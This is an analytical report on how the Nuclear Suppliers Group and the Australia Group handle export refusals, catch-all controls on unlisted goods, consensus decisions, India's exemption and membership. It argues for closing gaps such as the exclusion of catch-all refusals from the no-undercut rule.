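The State Department replied that the review had revealed no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance". That is too generous, since without a notice, nothing obliges another member to consult. But although the auditors showed that some notices were late or missing, they did not identify any buyer that obtained a refused item from a second member as a result. They had no way of knowing whether or how often this had happened.

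### What has changed since

The NSG still relies on its electronic system, which the United States runs. During the pandemic, its members also consulted over a secure video link, according to an NSG statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The Australia Group's 2015 guidelines encourage members to share catch-all refusals, a practice that GAO had found in 2002 to be only voluntary across the groups. The guidelines set no deadline for reporting refusals of listed goods, although GAO had recommended clear standards for prompt and complete reports.

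It is hard to tell whether members now report more of their refusals. The NSG's 2026 history in the IAEA circular gives no count of notices, consultations or undercut refusals. The 2002 figures are still useful evidence of how the system can fail, but they are a poor estimate of how often it fails today.

### What a low refusal rate means

*Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group* states that the Australia Group's controls are not a ban and that "most countries experience a very low export license denial rate". The presentation offers this as reassurance to traders, but a low denial rate is ambiguous evidence of how well the controls work.

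A low rate could be a sign of deterrence. Suspicious buyers may avoid members, and companies may not apply when they expect a refusal. Officials told GAO that Australia, France and Japan informally discouraged exporters from seeking licences they would probably not get. But the rate would also be low if members approved nearly everything, or if their companies sold only to reputable factories.

Harmless trade is probably the largest part of the explanation for the Australia Group, since many of the listed goods have ordinary commercial uses. This explanation does not rule out lax licensing by particular members. Detecting that would require comparing governments that receive similar applications for similar destinations, to see whether one refuses far fewer. The concentration of notices in three countries could indicate lax licensing elsewhere, but those three may simply export more of the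 listed goods.

Informal discouragement also weakens the no-undercut rule. A government that talks a company out of applying for an export licence stops the sale without issuing a refusal, so the other members receive no notice. If a company in another member country then takes the order, its government will find no record of a refusal and won't know which government to consult.

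## Catch-all controls on items not on any list

A catch-all control lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item if it is suspected to be for a weapons programme. Exporters have to apply for a licence to sell listed items, but licensing officers normally hear nothing about orders for unlisted goods, many of which a weapons programme also needs. Both groups ask their members to have catch-all controls. However, the Australia Group leaves catch-all refusals out of its no-undercut rule, so a buyer refused by one member can try the same order with a supplier in another member country.

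### Who has to spot the danger

Catch-all laws use up to three triggers, which place different demands on exporters. The least demanding applies when the government, often drawing on intelligence, informs an exporter that its goods may be meant for a weapons programme. The exporter must then apply for a licence but does not have to identify the risk itself.

Under another trigger, an exporter that knows about a weapons use must report it without being asked. This can be hard to enforce because prosecutors have to show what the company knew, and a company that asks its customers few questions will know little. The most demanding trigger applies when the exporter has grounds to suspect a weapons use. It gives companies a reason to look into odd orders, but they may struggle to tell how odd an order has to be to count as grounds for suspicion.

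American rules do not clearly separate knowledge from suspicion. In *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), who worked at the US Commerce Department, told exporters that the department counted "reason to believe" as knowledge. The department published examples of warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. A similar checklist from the Wassenaar Arrangement includes whether the customer has turned down the usual installation and training or offered to pay far more than the normal price.

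When the American rules were new, companies complained that they couldn't tell which buyers worried the government. In response, officials set up a process to inform them by letter or by publishing the buyer's name in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rule changes. The United States later used such letters to restrict sales of AI chips.

### From American law to the groups' guidelines

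The United States introduced its first catch-all controls in the early 1980s, for goods intended for nuclear uses. According to Nilsson, officials had realised that even one of the world's broadest control systems did not stop weapons programmes from using ordinary goods.

Before and during the Gulf War, American officials discovered that Iraq was using low-level dual-use items to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. In response, on 13 December 1990 the White House (1990) announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which would require licences for exports that might be related to such weapons. It also included worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, and penalties for Americans who knowingly helped to spread missiles or chemical weapons. The administration planned to bring the initiative into effect by 16 February 1991, before international inspectors had uncovered the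 full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme.

Nilsson also connects the initiative with the relaxation of export controls at the end of the Cold War. The Commerce Department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then, more than 95% of American exports were goods not on the department's control list. Catch-all controls made it easier to shorten the list, because the government could still stop occasional dangerous sales of items it had removed.

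The European Union included catch-all clauses in its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994. Its later regulations require every member state to apply the first two triggers but make the suspicion trigger optional. The EU's clauses also cover some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The law firm Akin Gump notes that the United States has considerably more legal authority than the EU to control exports for reasons outside the supplier groups' traditional aims.

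In June 2002 the Australia Group became the first supplier group to put a catch-all clause in its public guidelines, according to the press release reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002). At the same meeting, members lowered the threshold for fermenters from 100 litres to 20. The catch-all clause let governments stop a buyer who ordered just below the new threshold, if they knew about the buyer. The clause on what exporters must report uses almost the same words as the European regulation. Fifteen of the group's 33 member countries were then in the EU.

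In 2002 the Australia Group's catch-all clause applied only to members. By 2015 the group had moved it into the main guidelines, which adherents also promise to follow. The change has had little direct effect so far because there are so few adherents. Brockmann counted only one in 2025, Kazakhstan.

The NSG adopted its own catch-all mechanism at its 2004 plenary in Göteborg. According to the group's history, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the mechanism was meant to give members a national legal basis for controlling unlisted exports. Without one, an official who learns about a dangerous order may only be able to ask the company to turn it down. The history describes the decision as a response to a major proliferation crisis but doesn't name the crisis. It was most likely the exposure of Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, which President Bush had spoken about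 that February.

### The two clauses side by side

The Australia Group's catch-all clause is guideline 7 of its 2015 text. The NSG's is paragraph 5 of Part 2 of its guidelines, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment* (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2023). Paragraph 5 has the same wording in an earlier version (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2013).

| | Australia Group | NSG |
|---|---|---|
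| Government informs the exporter | Exporter needs a licence | Not mentioned |
| Exporter knows of a weapons use | Exporter must notify officials, who decide whether to require a licence | Not mentioned |
| Exporter suspects a weapons use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Activities covered | "Chemical or biological weapons activities", undefined | "Nuclear explosive activity", defined |
| National discretion | Officials decide what to do about a notification | Members follow their "domestic licensing practices" |
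| Sharing refusals | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| No-undercut rule | Does not apply | No published exclusion |

The Australia Group sets a lower threshold for governments than for companies. Officials can require a licence if the goods "may be intended" for weapons. An exporter has to notify the authorities only if it is aware that the goods "are intended" for weapons, so it does not have to report a mere suspicion about a customer.

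Under the NSG's text, members should require a licence for unlisted goods that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. Read literally, this would apply even to an exporter with no idea who its customer was. A government could hardly punish such an exporter for failing to apply, so each member has to decide for itself when to require a licence. One member could require a licence only after officials inform the exporter, while another could act on suspicion, and both would be following the text. The Australia Group's clause is more precise, so it gives members a firmer common minimum.

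The NSG's catch-all clause is also narrower than its rules for listed dual-use goods, because it mentions only nuclear explosive activity. This covers work on a bomb or its parts, from research to maintenance. Under the rules for listed goods, members should refuse sales for either nuclear explosive activity or unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity in states without nuclear weapons. An example of the latter is running an enrichment plant that has no obligation to accept IAEA inspection.

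This matters because a weapons programme has to buy equipment for making plutonium or enriched uranium as well as for the bomb. The inverters that Pakistan sought in the 1970s, for example, were for enrichment. A government can still stop a sale if it can show that an enrichment plant is connected with a bomb. This is harder if the country says it wants the uranium for power stations and nobody has found a weapon design. Both groups let members go beyond the paragraph and apply the guidelines to items outside the lists, but nothing obliges them to.

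### An order for forty valves

Suppose a trading company orders forty corrosion-resistant valves from a manufacturer in country B. Each is one size smaller than the smallest valve on either group's lists. The valves could be used in a fertiliser works, a nerve-agent plant or a uranium enrichment plant. The trader will say only that they are for an industrial customer.

Under the Australia Group's text, the manufacturer can ship the valves without a licence. It may find the order odd, but it isn't aware of any weapons use, so it doesn't have to report anything. It would need a licence only if B's government informed it of a risk, or if B's own law also required a licence on suspicion and the trader's evasiveness counted as grounds.

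If B relied on the NSG's text instead, the outcome would depend entirely on B's national law. Officials who suspected an enrichment plant would also need a reason to connect it with a bomb.

Now suppose that B's intelligence service learns that the trader has been supplying a nerve-agent programme. Officials inform the manufacturer, then refuse its licence application. The trader sends the same order to a manufacturer in country A, whose intelligence service has never heard of the trader. Because the valves are unlisted, A's manufacturer doesn't apply for a licence and A's officials never see the order. The valves leave for the nerve-agent plant although both governments and both manufacturers have followed the guidelines.

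If the valves had been one size larger, A's manufacturer would have needed a licence and the no-undercut rule would have applied.

B could close part of the gap by voluntarily telling A about the refusal. A's officials could then inform their own valve makers, which would create a licence requirement in A. If they could not identify every company that makes or stocks such valves, they could publish the catch-all measure, as the Czech Republic does on a ministry website in such cases.

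Even then, A could grant the licence without consulting B, because the Australia Group's no-undercut rule does not apply to catch-all refusals. Extending the rule to cover them would not be enough on its own. The rule applies when a government is about to grant a licence, and nobody in A will apply for one if B does not share its refusal. The members' freedom not to share catch-all refusals is therefore the more serious weakness.

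### Should the no-undercut rule cover catch-all refusals?

The Australia Group gives no reason for the exclusion, which has been in its guidelines since 2002. One plausible reason is secrecy. A government can refuse to export a listed chemical because of a general policy towards the buyer's country, so the refusal need not reveal much. But a government that refuses a shipment of ordinary valves probably knows something about that particular buyer, so even a notice without details could expose a source.

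The evidence may also be weak, and circulating a suspicion among more than 40 governments could ruin an honest trader who never learns of the accusation and so cannot answer it. Because a catch-all refusal can apply to almost any product, officials might also have to check notices about pumps, pipes and laboratory glassware before approving routine sales. If governments found this burdensome, they might quietly discourage exporters instead of refusing licences.

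These are good reasons for care, but they don't justify excluding every catch-all refusal. When the goods look harmless, other licensing officers most need information about the buyer. A notice can name the buyer and the goods without revealing how the government knows about them. Some governments already publish more than that. The United States publishes the names of certain buyers, and Romania publishes its catch-all orders in its official gazette, after which they apply to any exporter involved in an essentially identical transaction. The no-undercut rule also requires only a consultation, so A would keep the right to disagree with B.

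The European Union provides the best evidence that a broader rule can work. Its 2009 regulation required member states to report refusals and consult one another on unlisted goods as well as listed ones. National authorities exchanged the notices by secure electronic means, kept them confidential and reviewed their refusals every three years. All 27 EU states belong to the Australia Group, so a majority of its 42 member countries have already accepted such a rule among themselves. They may trust one another more than they trust the other members, but the group could allow for this by letting a government withhold a notice when sharing it would expose a source.

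The NSG's published texts do not contain the Australia Group's exclusion. Its 1992 procedures for notices and consultation apply to refusals of "dual-use equipment or technology", which, read literally, could include an unlisted valve. But the procedures probably cover only listed items, because they are twelve years older than the catch-all paragraph, and members would not need to "encourage" the sharing of catch-all refusals if the procedures already required it. The groups therefore probably differ less in practice than on paper, since an NSG member cannot consult about a refusal it does not know about.

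### Uneven use among members

Members differ in what they require of exporters even under a shared law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) lists seven of the 27 EU states as having adopted the optional suspicion trigger: Austria, Croatia, Finland, Hungary, Latvia, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. In Belgium it applied in Flanders and Wallonia. Germany, France and Italy, the EU's largest economies, were among the 19 without it. A Dutch manufacturer with good grounds to suspect the valve trader would have needed a licence, whereas a German one with the same suspicion would have needed one only if officials had informed it.

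More states had tightened the rules for brokers, who arrange sales between other countries. Fourteen had extended their brokering controls to unlisted goods, to military uses in embargoed countries, or both. The valve trader could therefore have faced different rules depending on where its office was.

Procedures also varied. Around 2020, a catch-all decision in Greece lasted two months or until the government withdrew it, while one in Italy lasted three years and was renewable. Finland's decisions covered an exporter's parent company and subsidiaries in Finland, but Germany's did not cover related companies, so a German group might have been able to make the sale through a different subsidiary. Portugal answered an exporter's report within ten days. In France, an exporter that heard nothing had to wait nine months before the silence legally counted as a refusal. The European Commission had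 once proposed a limit of 20 working days for answering, but too few member states supported it.

Japan long exempted exports to its most trusted destinations, including the United States, Australia and the EU states, from catch-all controls. According to a guide for exporters by the Japanese company Timewell, an amendment in 2025 changed this. The exemption had saved paperwork on the safest sales, but a buyer could have exploited it by ordering through a front company in one of the trusted countries.

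These legal differences are weak evidence of how many dangerous sales each country stops. A government with good intelligence and only the first trigger may stop more sales than a government whose companies ignore its suspicion clause. A proper comparison would need figures on how often each government has used its catch-all powers and how often it has refused the licence, and neither group publishes these. The legal differences do show where a buyer would have an easier time, at least if its order looks strange to the company but no intelligence service has noticed it.

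### Controlling new technology before listing it

Governments often turn to catch-all controls before listing a fast-changing technology, partly because it is hard to define. Brockmann adds that they may not yet agree on its risks. Australia Group members may disagree about whether a new laboratory instrument is dangerous, and a single objection can keep it off the list. A catch-all control needs neither a technical definition nor consensus, so a government can act as soon as it learns about a suspicious buyer. Brockmann also wants the Australia Group to put more emphasis on non-list controls for intangible transfers, such as know-how that a scientist shares online.

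The argument is convincing about speed, but catch-all controls work only if someone recognises the danger. In a new field, many sellers are start-ups or university laboratories without an export-control officer. They may not know that their product could help to make a weapon, so the knowledge trigger has little effect. Their customers may also be new and have no record for an intelligence service to find.

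Before the Australia Group listed peptide synthesisers in 2024, for example, officials could use a catch-all control to stop a sale to a laboratory they already suspected. With the listing, officials also see orders from buyers they have never heard of, which they cannot do through a catch-all control.

Relying on catch-alls also brings back the competition that the groups exist to prevent. If one government tells its only maker of a new instrument that a sale is too risky, a rival in another member country can take the order without a licence. Nilsson admitted that the American controls had at times burdened industry, and he wanted "all responsible countries" to adopt similar ones. But even if every member has a catch-all law, the rival's government has to know about the buyer before it can apply the law. Catch-all controls are therefore most useful as a stopgap while only one or two members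 make a product. As more members make it, the case for listing it strengthens, even if the first entry is imperfect and members have to revise it within a few years.

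## Decisions by consensus

The NSG and the Australia Group decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if no member objects. Both groups use this rule for list entries, guidelines and new members, and the NSG also uses it to choose its chair.

Consensus is easier to reach than a unanimous vote because a government that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent, without having to say yes on the record. The NSG's guidelines require "unanimous consent" for changes to their own text, which in practice means consensus.

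The Australia Group's silence procedure, which it used for the Novichok precursors in 2020, applies the same test by correspondence, so members don't have to wait for a meeting. A government with no opinion doesn't have to do anything before the deadline.

### Who decides what

| | NSG | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest body | Plenary, once a year | Plenary, once a year, usually in Paris |
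| Work on guidelines and lists | Consultative Group | Implementation Meeting, which usually has the final word on lists |
| Technical advice | Technical Experts Group, when the Consultative Group asks | Permanent meeting of experts on new technologies |
| Chair | Rotates, usually every year | Always Australia |
| Administration | No secretariat or general budget | Secretariat in Australia's foreign ministry |

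NSG members share the administrative work. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and keeps the official record, and Germany hosts the public website. The current chair works with the previous and next chairs on outreach to other countries. Each chair serves for only about a year. Brockmann writes that groups with rotating chairs have often limited themselves to initiatives they could finish in that time, and have struggled to find volunteers for the chair or agree on candidates.

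Australia can pursue an idea for as long as it takes, and its officials remember why earlier ones failed. It also carries most of the burden, since its agencies also chair the technical meetings. Brockmann sees a risk that other members will become complacent and leave the agenda to Australia.

### Naming countries of concern

The Australia Group's chair issues a public statement in the chair's own name after each plenary. In principle, members don't have to negotiate its wording, so no single government can block it. Brockmann says the text has always had consensus in practice, but that issuing it as a chair's statement has left more room to name particular countries. In 2026 the chair could therefore attribute a pattern of chemical attacks to Russia.

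The NSG has found it harder to agree on public statements. According to SIPRI, the three groups that include Russia had difficulty in 2023 agreeing on decisions including plenary statements and the appointment of chairs. The NSG's 2025 plenary in Cape Town ended with a chair's statement, published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation (2025) as *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. It contains four paragraphs and no mention of a specific country of concern. Its only comment on the world situation is that members "exchanged perspectives on the current global geopolitical environment". In 2019 the group still called publicly for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but the UN Security Council had already demanded this with Russian and Chinese votes.

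The Cape Town statement suggests that membership matters more than format. Australia can criticise Russia without offending any member of the Australia Group, because Russia does not belong to it. Russia does belong to the NSG, so an NSG chair who criticised it would be accusing a member whose agreement the group needs for its next decision.

### The exemption for India

In 2008 the consensus rule failed to protect the NSG's most important condition of supply, full-scope safeguards. The United States needed the NSG to exempt India from this condition in order to carry out the plans for civil nuclear trade announced in July 2005. American, French and Russian companies all hoped to build reactors in India. Indian officials were forecasting a tenfold increase in nuclear capacity by 2020, a forecast that *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* calls unfounded. From 2006 some American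 strategists also said openly that the deal was a way to offset China's growing power.

Washington first considered asking for an exemption based on criteria that India would have to meet. It then joined France and Russia in insisting on a unique exception, with no conditions or criteria, probably because Israel or Pakistan, also outside the NPT, might have met published criteria and demanded the same treatment. China called for "non-discrimination", which many members understood as a request to consider Pakistan's interests equally.

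The most prominent critics of India's exemption were Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear power stations and little nuclear industry. They regarded the NPT as the basis of nuclear trade, and India had never joined it. Fandom's user-written entry *Nuclear Suppliers Group* adds Norway and Switzerland to the states with reservations and reports that a meeting on 21 and 22 August 2008 ended without agreement. The United States put diplomatic pressure on reluctant governments, and in September the group adopted the exemption by consensus.

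The final statement took account of both positions. According to the NSG's history in the IAEA circular, it noted steps that India had taken voluntarily:

- India had undertaken to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, and the IAEA's board had approved a safeguards agreement for the civilian ones.
- It had promised to sign an Additional Protocol, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons.
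- It had promised to support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and had strengthened its export controls and adhered to the NSG's guidelines.

NSG members may sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards, based on India's "commitments and actions". They report the trigger-list sales they approve and consult regularly about the policy. They can also call a special meeting, a provision presumably meant for a new Indian nuclear test. Trade does not end automatically if India breaks a promise, and no other country can qualify by making the same promises.

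Consensus made the critics easier to overcome than a unanimous vote might have, because they only had to stop objecting, not support the exemption. Each government that gave way left the others more isolated. A last objector would have had to face the United States, France, Russia and India alone, and none of the small states had a commercial interest that would have made this worthwhile.

China could have withstood the pressure, yet it let the exemption pass. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* finds this somewhat surprising and suggests that China may have expected the exemption to show that the rule was no longer absolute, which would reduce objections to its own reactor sales to Pakistan. When the United States later lobbied for India to become a full member, China did object, and India stayed out. The defenders of the full-scope condition in 2008 had been weak. The right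 to block a decision is therefore most useful to a powerful state with its own reasons to use it.

### What the exemption did to the rule

The NSG's official position is that the rule still stands, since the exemption rests on India's commitments and applies only to sales that satisfy every other provision of the guidelines. Members say they have reported and consulted on it at every regular plenary and Consultative Group meeting since 2008. Critics warned before the exemption that other suppliers would treat the guidelines as optional if the United States could rewrite them for a friendly country.

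The official account is right that India's exemption is narrow. Members have not granted one to Pakistan or Israel. To justify its later reactors at Chashma, China cited the grandfather clause for old contracts, not India's exemption. Pakistani officials had spoken of these sales two years before the exemption, so it cannot have prompted China's plans.

The critics have the better argument on the principle. India may now run its inspected power stations on imported uranium and save its own for uninspected reactors, which the 1992 condition was meant to prevent. The exemption also made it awkward for the United States to criticize China's nuclear exports to Pakistan. If members had published criteria, they could at least have told other countries how to earn an exemption, although Pakistan might then have had a claim to one. Making an exception only for India limited the damage to one country,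 but it also made the rule appear to depend on a country's political friendships.

Consensus did protect a later restriction. In 2011 members made NPT membership a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing plants. India's exemption covers only sales that comply with the guidelines "as revised", so the change closed this market to India again. France cited the new condition when it refused to sell India enrichment equipment. India has told other suppliers that it would seek to reverse the amendment if it joined the group, but every member would have to agree.

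### List changes since 2022

Any NSG member can block the group's decisions, and Russia's war against Ukraine has set it against most other members. In June 2026 SIPRI said that Russia had been vetoing new control list items in the groups it belongs to (the NSG, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement). But the failed proposals SIPRI described were all in Wassenaar. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, also links the veto specifically to Wassenaar.

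The NSG has kept updating its lists. SIPRI found that all four supplier groups made a few changes in 2022, and Tropepi told the NPT conference that the NSG had adopted more after its 2023, 2024 and 2025 plenaries. Some already apply to exporters. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), on the European Union's dual-use list, cites the NSG's July 2024 list as a source. It also cites a Wassenaar list of December 2024, so Russia had not blocked every change even there.

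It is not established whether Russia has blocked any particular NSG item. SIPRI's backgrounder does not name one, and because NSG meetings are confidential, a proposal could fail without outsiders knowing. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, wrote before the 2023 plenary that tensions between members had made the guidelines and control lists difficult to amend. This supports SIPRI's general claim but does not show which members blocked which proposals.

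The changes that passed are limited evidence of harmony among members. The 2025 correction to the entry for turboexpanders, for example, was technical and unlikely to reduce any member's trade much. A better test would be an entry that hurt Russian exporters. Governments may also hold back proposals they expect Russia to reject, in which case the veto would have an effect even if Russia never used it. Russian obstruction began before the war, as experts had described it to American auditors in 2002.

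NSG members have at least continued to agree on a chair. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have held the post since the NPT's 2022 review conference, and Argentina has taken it again. All three are outside both NATO and Russia's military alliance, which may have made them acceptable to every member. But Argentina's return within a few years may mean that few other candidates are.

### Does like-mindedness make the Australia Group quick?

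The Australia Group has no participant in Russia's position, and Brockmann finds that it has agreed on list changes more consistently than any other supplier group. A calculation with invented numbers shows why one opponent matters more than a few extra participants. Suppose each of the group's 43 participants independently has a 0.2% chance of objecting to a proposal. The proposal then passes 92% of the time. With 48 such participants, it would pass 91% of the time. But if one of the 48 has a 50% chance of objecting, it would pass only 46% of the time.

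Like-mindedness helps members reach consensus only once there is a proposal to consider. Most of the delay in listing the Novichok precursors, for example, came before the Australia Group's formal decision. The group meets at most twice a year, and analysts whom Brockmann cites also blame the delay on a lack of high-level political support. Members who agree about Russia may still disagree about whether a new instrument is dangerous, whether buyers can get it elsewhere and how much trade they would lose by controlling it.

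The Australia Group has a weaker record on reform than on its control lists. Brockmann finds no major reform in the ten years to 2025, although the biotechnology industry had spread to many more countries and some analysts had expected more from such like-minded members. The group publishes very little guidance on how to apply its controls, whereas the NSG and Wassenaar publish a good deal. It created a procedure for adherents in 2014, but it has not explained on its website what adherents would gain, and only Kazakhstan has used the procedure.

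The Australia Group has been slow to reform itself, though no hostile veto explains this. Permanent Australian leadership and familiar procedures may have made members comfortable enough that nobody felt much need for change. The group's larger steps mostly followed shocks, such as the Rabta affair and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSG likewise describes its 1978 guidelines, 1992 dual-use controls and 2004 catch-all clause as responses to major crises. It has not been much more active than the Australia Group in recent years, and last made a big change to its conditions of supply in 2011. Having like-minded members makes the Australia Group more reliable than the NSG at routine updates, but there is little sign that it makes the group quicker to reform.

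### Voting and opt-outs

Consensus suits groups that cannot punish their members. Each government has to write the guidelines into its own law and apply them to its own companies, and it is more likely to do so if it has accepted them. An outvoted member could ignore the result. France came to the first NSG meeting in 1975 on the promise that decisions would be made by common agreement, and this rule still helps keep members committed to the guidelines. Consensus also makes agreed restrictions hard to loosen, as India found with those on enrichment equipment.

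Consensus lets one government hold up all the others, and this becomes more likely as a group grows. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* argues that the NSG could not work effectively under its consensus rule if membership kept expanding significantly. Powerful suppliers might then interpret the guidelines for themselves, because the group could not agree on what they meant. Some members would probably call for a permanent secretariat or a treaty, though it is unclear whether either would restrain a large supplier.

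Majority voting would stop Russia from blocking a list entry, but it would also remove most of Russia's reason to stay. The 27 EU states could win a simple majority of the NSG's 48 votes on their own. A two-thirds majority would take 32 votes, which the EU states could reach with the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia. Under either rule, China and Russia could lose every contested vote, and both would first have to consent to the change.

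Opt-outs are more realistic. A member that objected to a change could decline to apply it while the others went ahead. Members can already do something like this informally, because both groups' guidelines allow them to control more than the lists require. The G8 countries did so in 2009 with the NSG's draft criteria for enrichment plants. Several governments have also individually adopted controls that Russia blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A formal opt-out would add a common text and could extend the duty to consult about refused exports to every member that accepted the change.

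The danger that buyers would turn to a member that had opted out depends on what that member can sell. If Russia rejected an entry for an instrument that only American, German and Japanese companies make, the others would lose little by controlling it without Russia. But Russia is a major exporter of power reactors, so if it did not accept a condition on their supply, buyers could order from it instead. Opt-outs would therefore work better for new list entries than for the NSG's conditions of supply, where the group still needs its largest exporters to agree.

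## Who may join, and the objections of excluded states

Both groups admit only suppliers and decide by consensus. A country that joins either group therefore gains a veto over its later decisions, so existing members have reason to be careful about whom they admit. Each group has admitted just two countries since 2010. Many other countries now use the groups' lists without having helped to write them. At the United Nations, a growing number have voted for resolutions that criticise the groups' controls.

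### What an applicant has to show

The Australia Group publishes seven criteria for membership. An applicant must be a party in good standing to the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions. It must make, export or tranship listed goods, follow the guidelines, license every item on the lists and punish violations. It must also be able to exchange confidential information, including denial notifications. Finally, it should take part in a way that makes the group more effective. This last criterion is vague enough for members to turn down a country that meets the other six.

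The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* page has a shorter list of five factors. An applicant should be able to supply listed items (including goods in transit), follow the guidelines, have export controls based in law and support non-proliferation generally. It should also belong to and fully comply with the NPT, one of five regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, or an equivalent agreement.

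Australia Group members have to apply their admission criteria more strictly than NSG members do. The NSG's history in the IAEA circular describes its five criteria as factors that members should consider "among others". According to Brockmann, an applicant to the Australia Group has to meet all the criteria "without exception or exemptions". India has relied on the NSG's looser wording.

To apply to the Australia Group, a country first sends the chair a note expressing interest. Members then use a silence procedure to decide whether to open a formal application, so that the country doesn't prepare one they aren't ready to consider. If they do, the country submits details of its laws, members question it, and they decide by consensus whether to admit it. The NSG also admits members by consensus, but since its 2001 plenary in Aspen it has expected applicants to have already declared that they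 follow its guidelines.

Applicants must be suppliers or transit countries, so a country that only buys controlled goods cannot join either group. This keeps the groups small and focused on licensing. It also denies a vote to many of the countries most affected by the rules, even if every member wants them to have one.

### Similar growth, similar members

The NSG began with seven states, and the Australia Group began with fifteen and grew to seventeen before the end of 1985. The table counts today's members by the year they joined. It combines the NSG's list with Brockmann's account and a table in the WTO's *Australia Group*, a chapter by the group's secretariat.

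| Year of joining | NSG | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1990 | 27 | 20 |
| 1991–2000 | 12 | 12 |
| 2001–2010 | 7 | 8 |
| 2011–2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 48 | 42 |

The NSG's figures date each country from the year it accepted the guidelines. Eleven countries did so between 1980 and 1990, when the full group was not meeting, so they had no forum in which to discuss the rules. The Australia Group's participants include the European Union as well as countries, and the EU has full voting rights there, whereas the European Commission is only an observer in the NSG.

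Most of the later growth in both groups came from Europe. Five former members of the Warsaw Pact joined the Australia Group between 1993 and 1995, and in 2004 it admitted the five EU members that had not yet joined. Its newest members are Mexico (2013) and India (2018), while the NSG's are Mexico (2012) and Serbia (2013).

The two groups now have 41 countries in common. India belongs only to the Australia Group, and seven countries belong only to the NSG: Belarus, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa. The groups therefore differ much more in which of these eight countries have a veto than in size or geography.

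Brockmann wants the Australia Group to recruit more widely. In the longer term, he would invite emerging economies with active biotechnology industries and mature export controls.

### Following the rules from outside

An adherent promises to follow a group's guidelines and lists without becoming a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence* page lists six adherents: Israel (2004), India, Pakistan and Namibia (all 2016), Jordan (2017) and the United Arab Emirates (2022). To adhere, a government writes to the head of the IAEA, which publishes the letter. The NSG does not check whether the government keeps its promise. Adherents gain no "rights or privileges", although the group may brief them on changes to the lists.

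India and Pakistan declared adherence nine days apart in May 2016, and Pakistan applied for membership the day after its declaration. For both, adherence was a step towards applying, so the figure of six overstates how many countries are content to follow the rules as outsiders.

Kazakhstan was still the Australia Group's only adherent in 2025. Chile said in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not sent formal notice three years later. Brockmann suggests several reasons for the lack of interest. Governments may regard adherence as second-class membership or dislike limiting their freedom of action. Some believe carrying out the two weapons conventions is enough. The group has also promised adherents little beyond "a broader range of information", although in practice Kazakhstan gets invitations, briefings on list changes and offers of help.

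A government can also get most of the benefits of good export controls without adhering. Brockmann cites research suggesting that countries that adopted comprehensive controls became more trusted partners for trade in advanced technology. If so, the trust presumably comes from the controls, which a country can adopt by copying the published lists. Formally declaring adherence adds a political commitment but gives the country no vote and no access to information about exports other governments have refused.

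### Resolution 1540 and the European list

The UN Security Council gave the groups' standards a much wider reach when it adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made governments more willing to accept export controls as a defence against terrorism. According to the Acronym Institute, the resolution's first three operative paragraphs create legal obligations because they say what "all states shall" do, while the rest carry only political weight. The third paragraph requires states to maintain "appropriate effective" export and trans-shipment controls.

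The preamble, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), welcomes the work of "multilateral arrangements which contribute to non-proliferation", which must include the supplier groups. It adds that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, and that peaceful aims should not be used as a cover for proliferation. Both the groups' members and their critics can cite that sentence in support of their position.

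Since the resolution did not include a list of goods, a government writing its first export-control law had to find one. Many chose the European Union's dual-use list, which merges the lists of all four supplier groups. Brockmann reports that most states that have set up controls since 2004 use some version of the Australia Group's lists, either directly or through the EU list. European and American training programmes encouraged this. On the nuclear side, parties to the NPT agreed in 2010 to encourage one another to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" for their export controls, and Tropepi told the 2026 review conference that many states had brought their systems into line with the NSG's.

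The groups' members describe their lists as a public good, and a ready-made list is useful to a small customs service. But the resolution also made rules that the groups call voluntary the usual way to meet a binding duty, on which only the Security Council's fifteen members had voted. The Acronym Institute found that some distrust remained after the drafters had dealt with many of the objections, and thought it might have more to do with how the Council made the resolution than with what the resolution said.

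### India's two applications

India applied to both groups within a few years of each other. The Australia Group admitted it in January 2018, but the NSG has not. India was already a party to the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions, so it met the Australia Group's treaty criterion. It has since become an active member. *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025), from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, notes that members at the 2025 plenary recognised the work of the Indian Chemical Council and Indian companies.

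India cannot meet the NSG's treaty factor in the same way. The NPT doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to give up its nuclear weapons to join the treaty. The chemical and biological weapons conventions make no such distinction between their parties.

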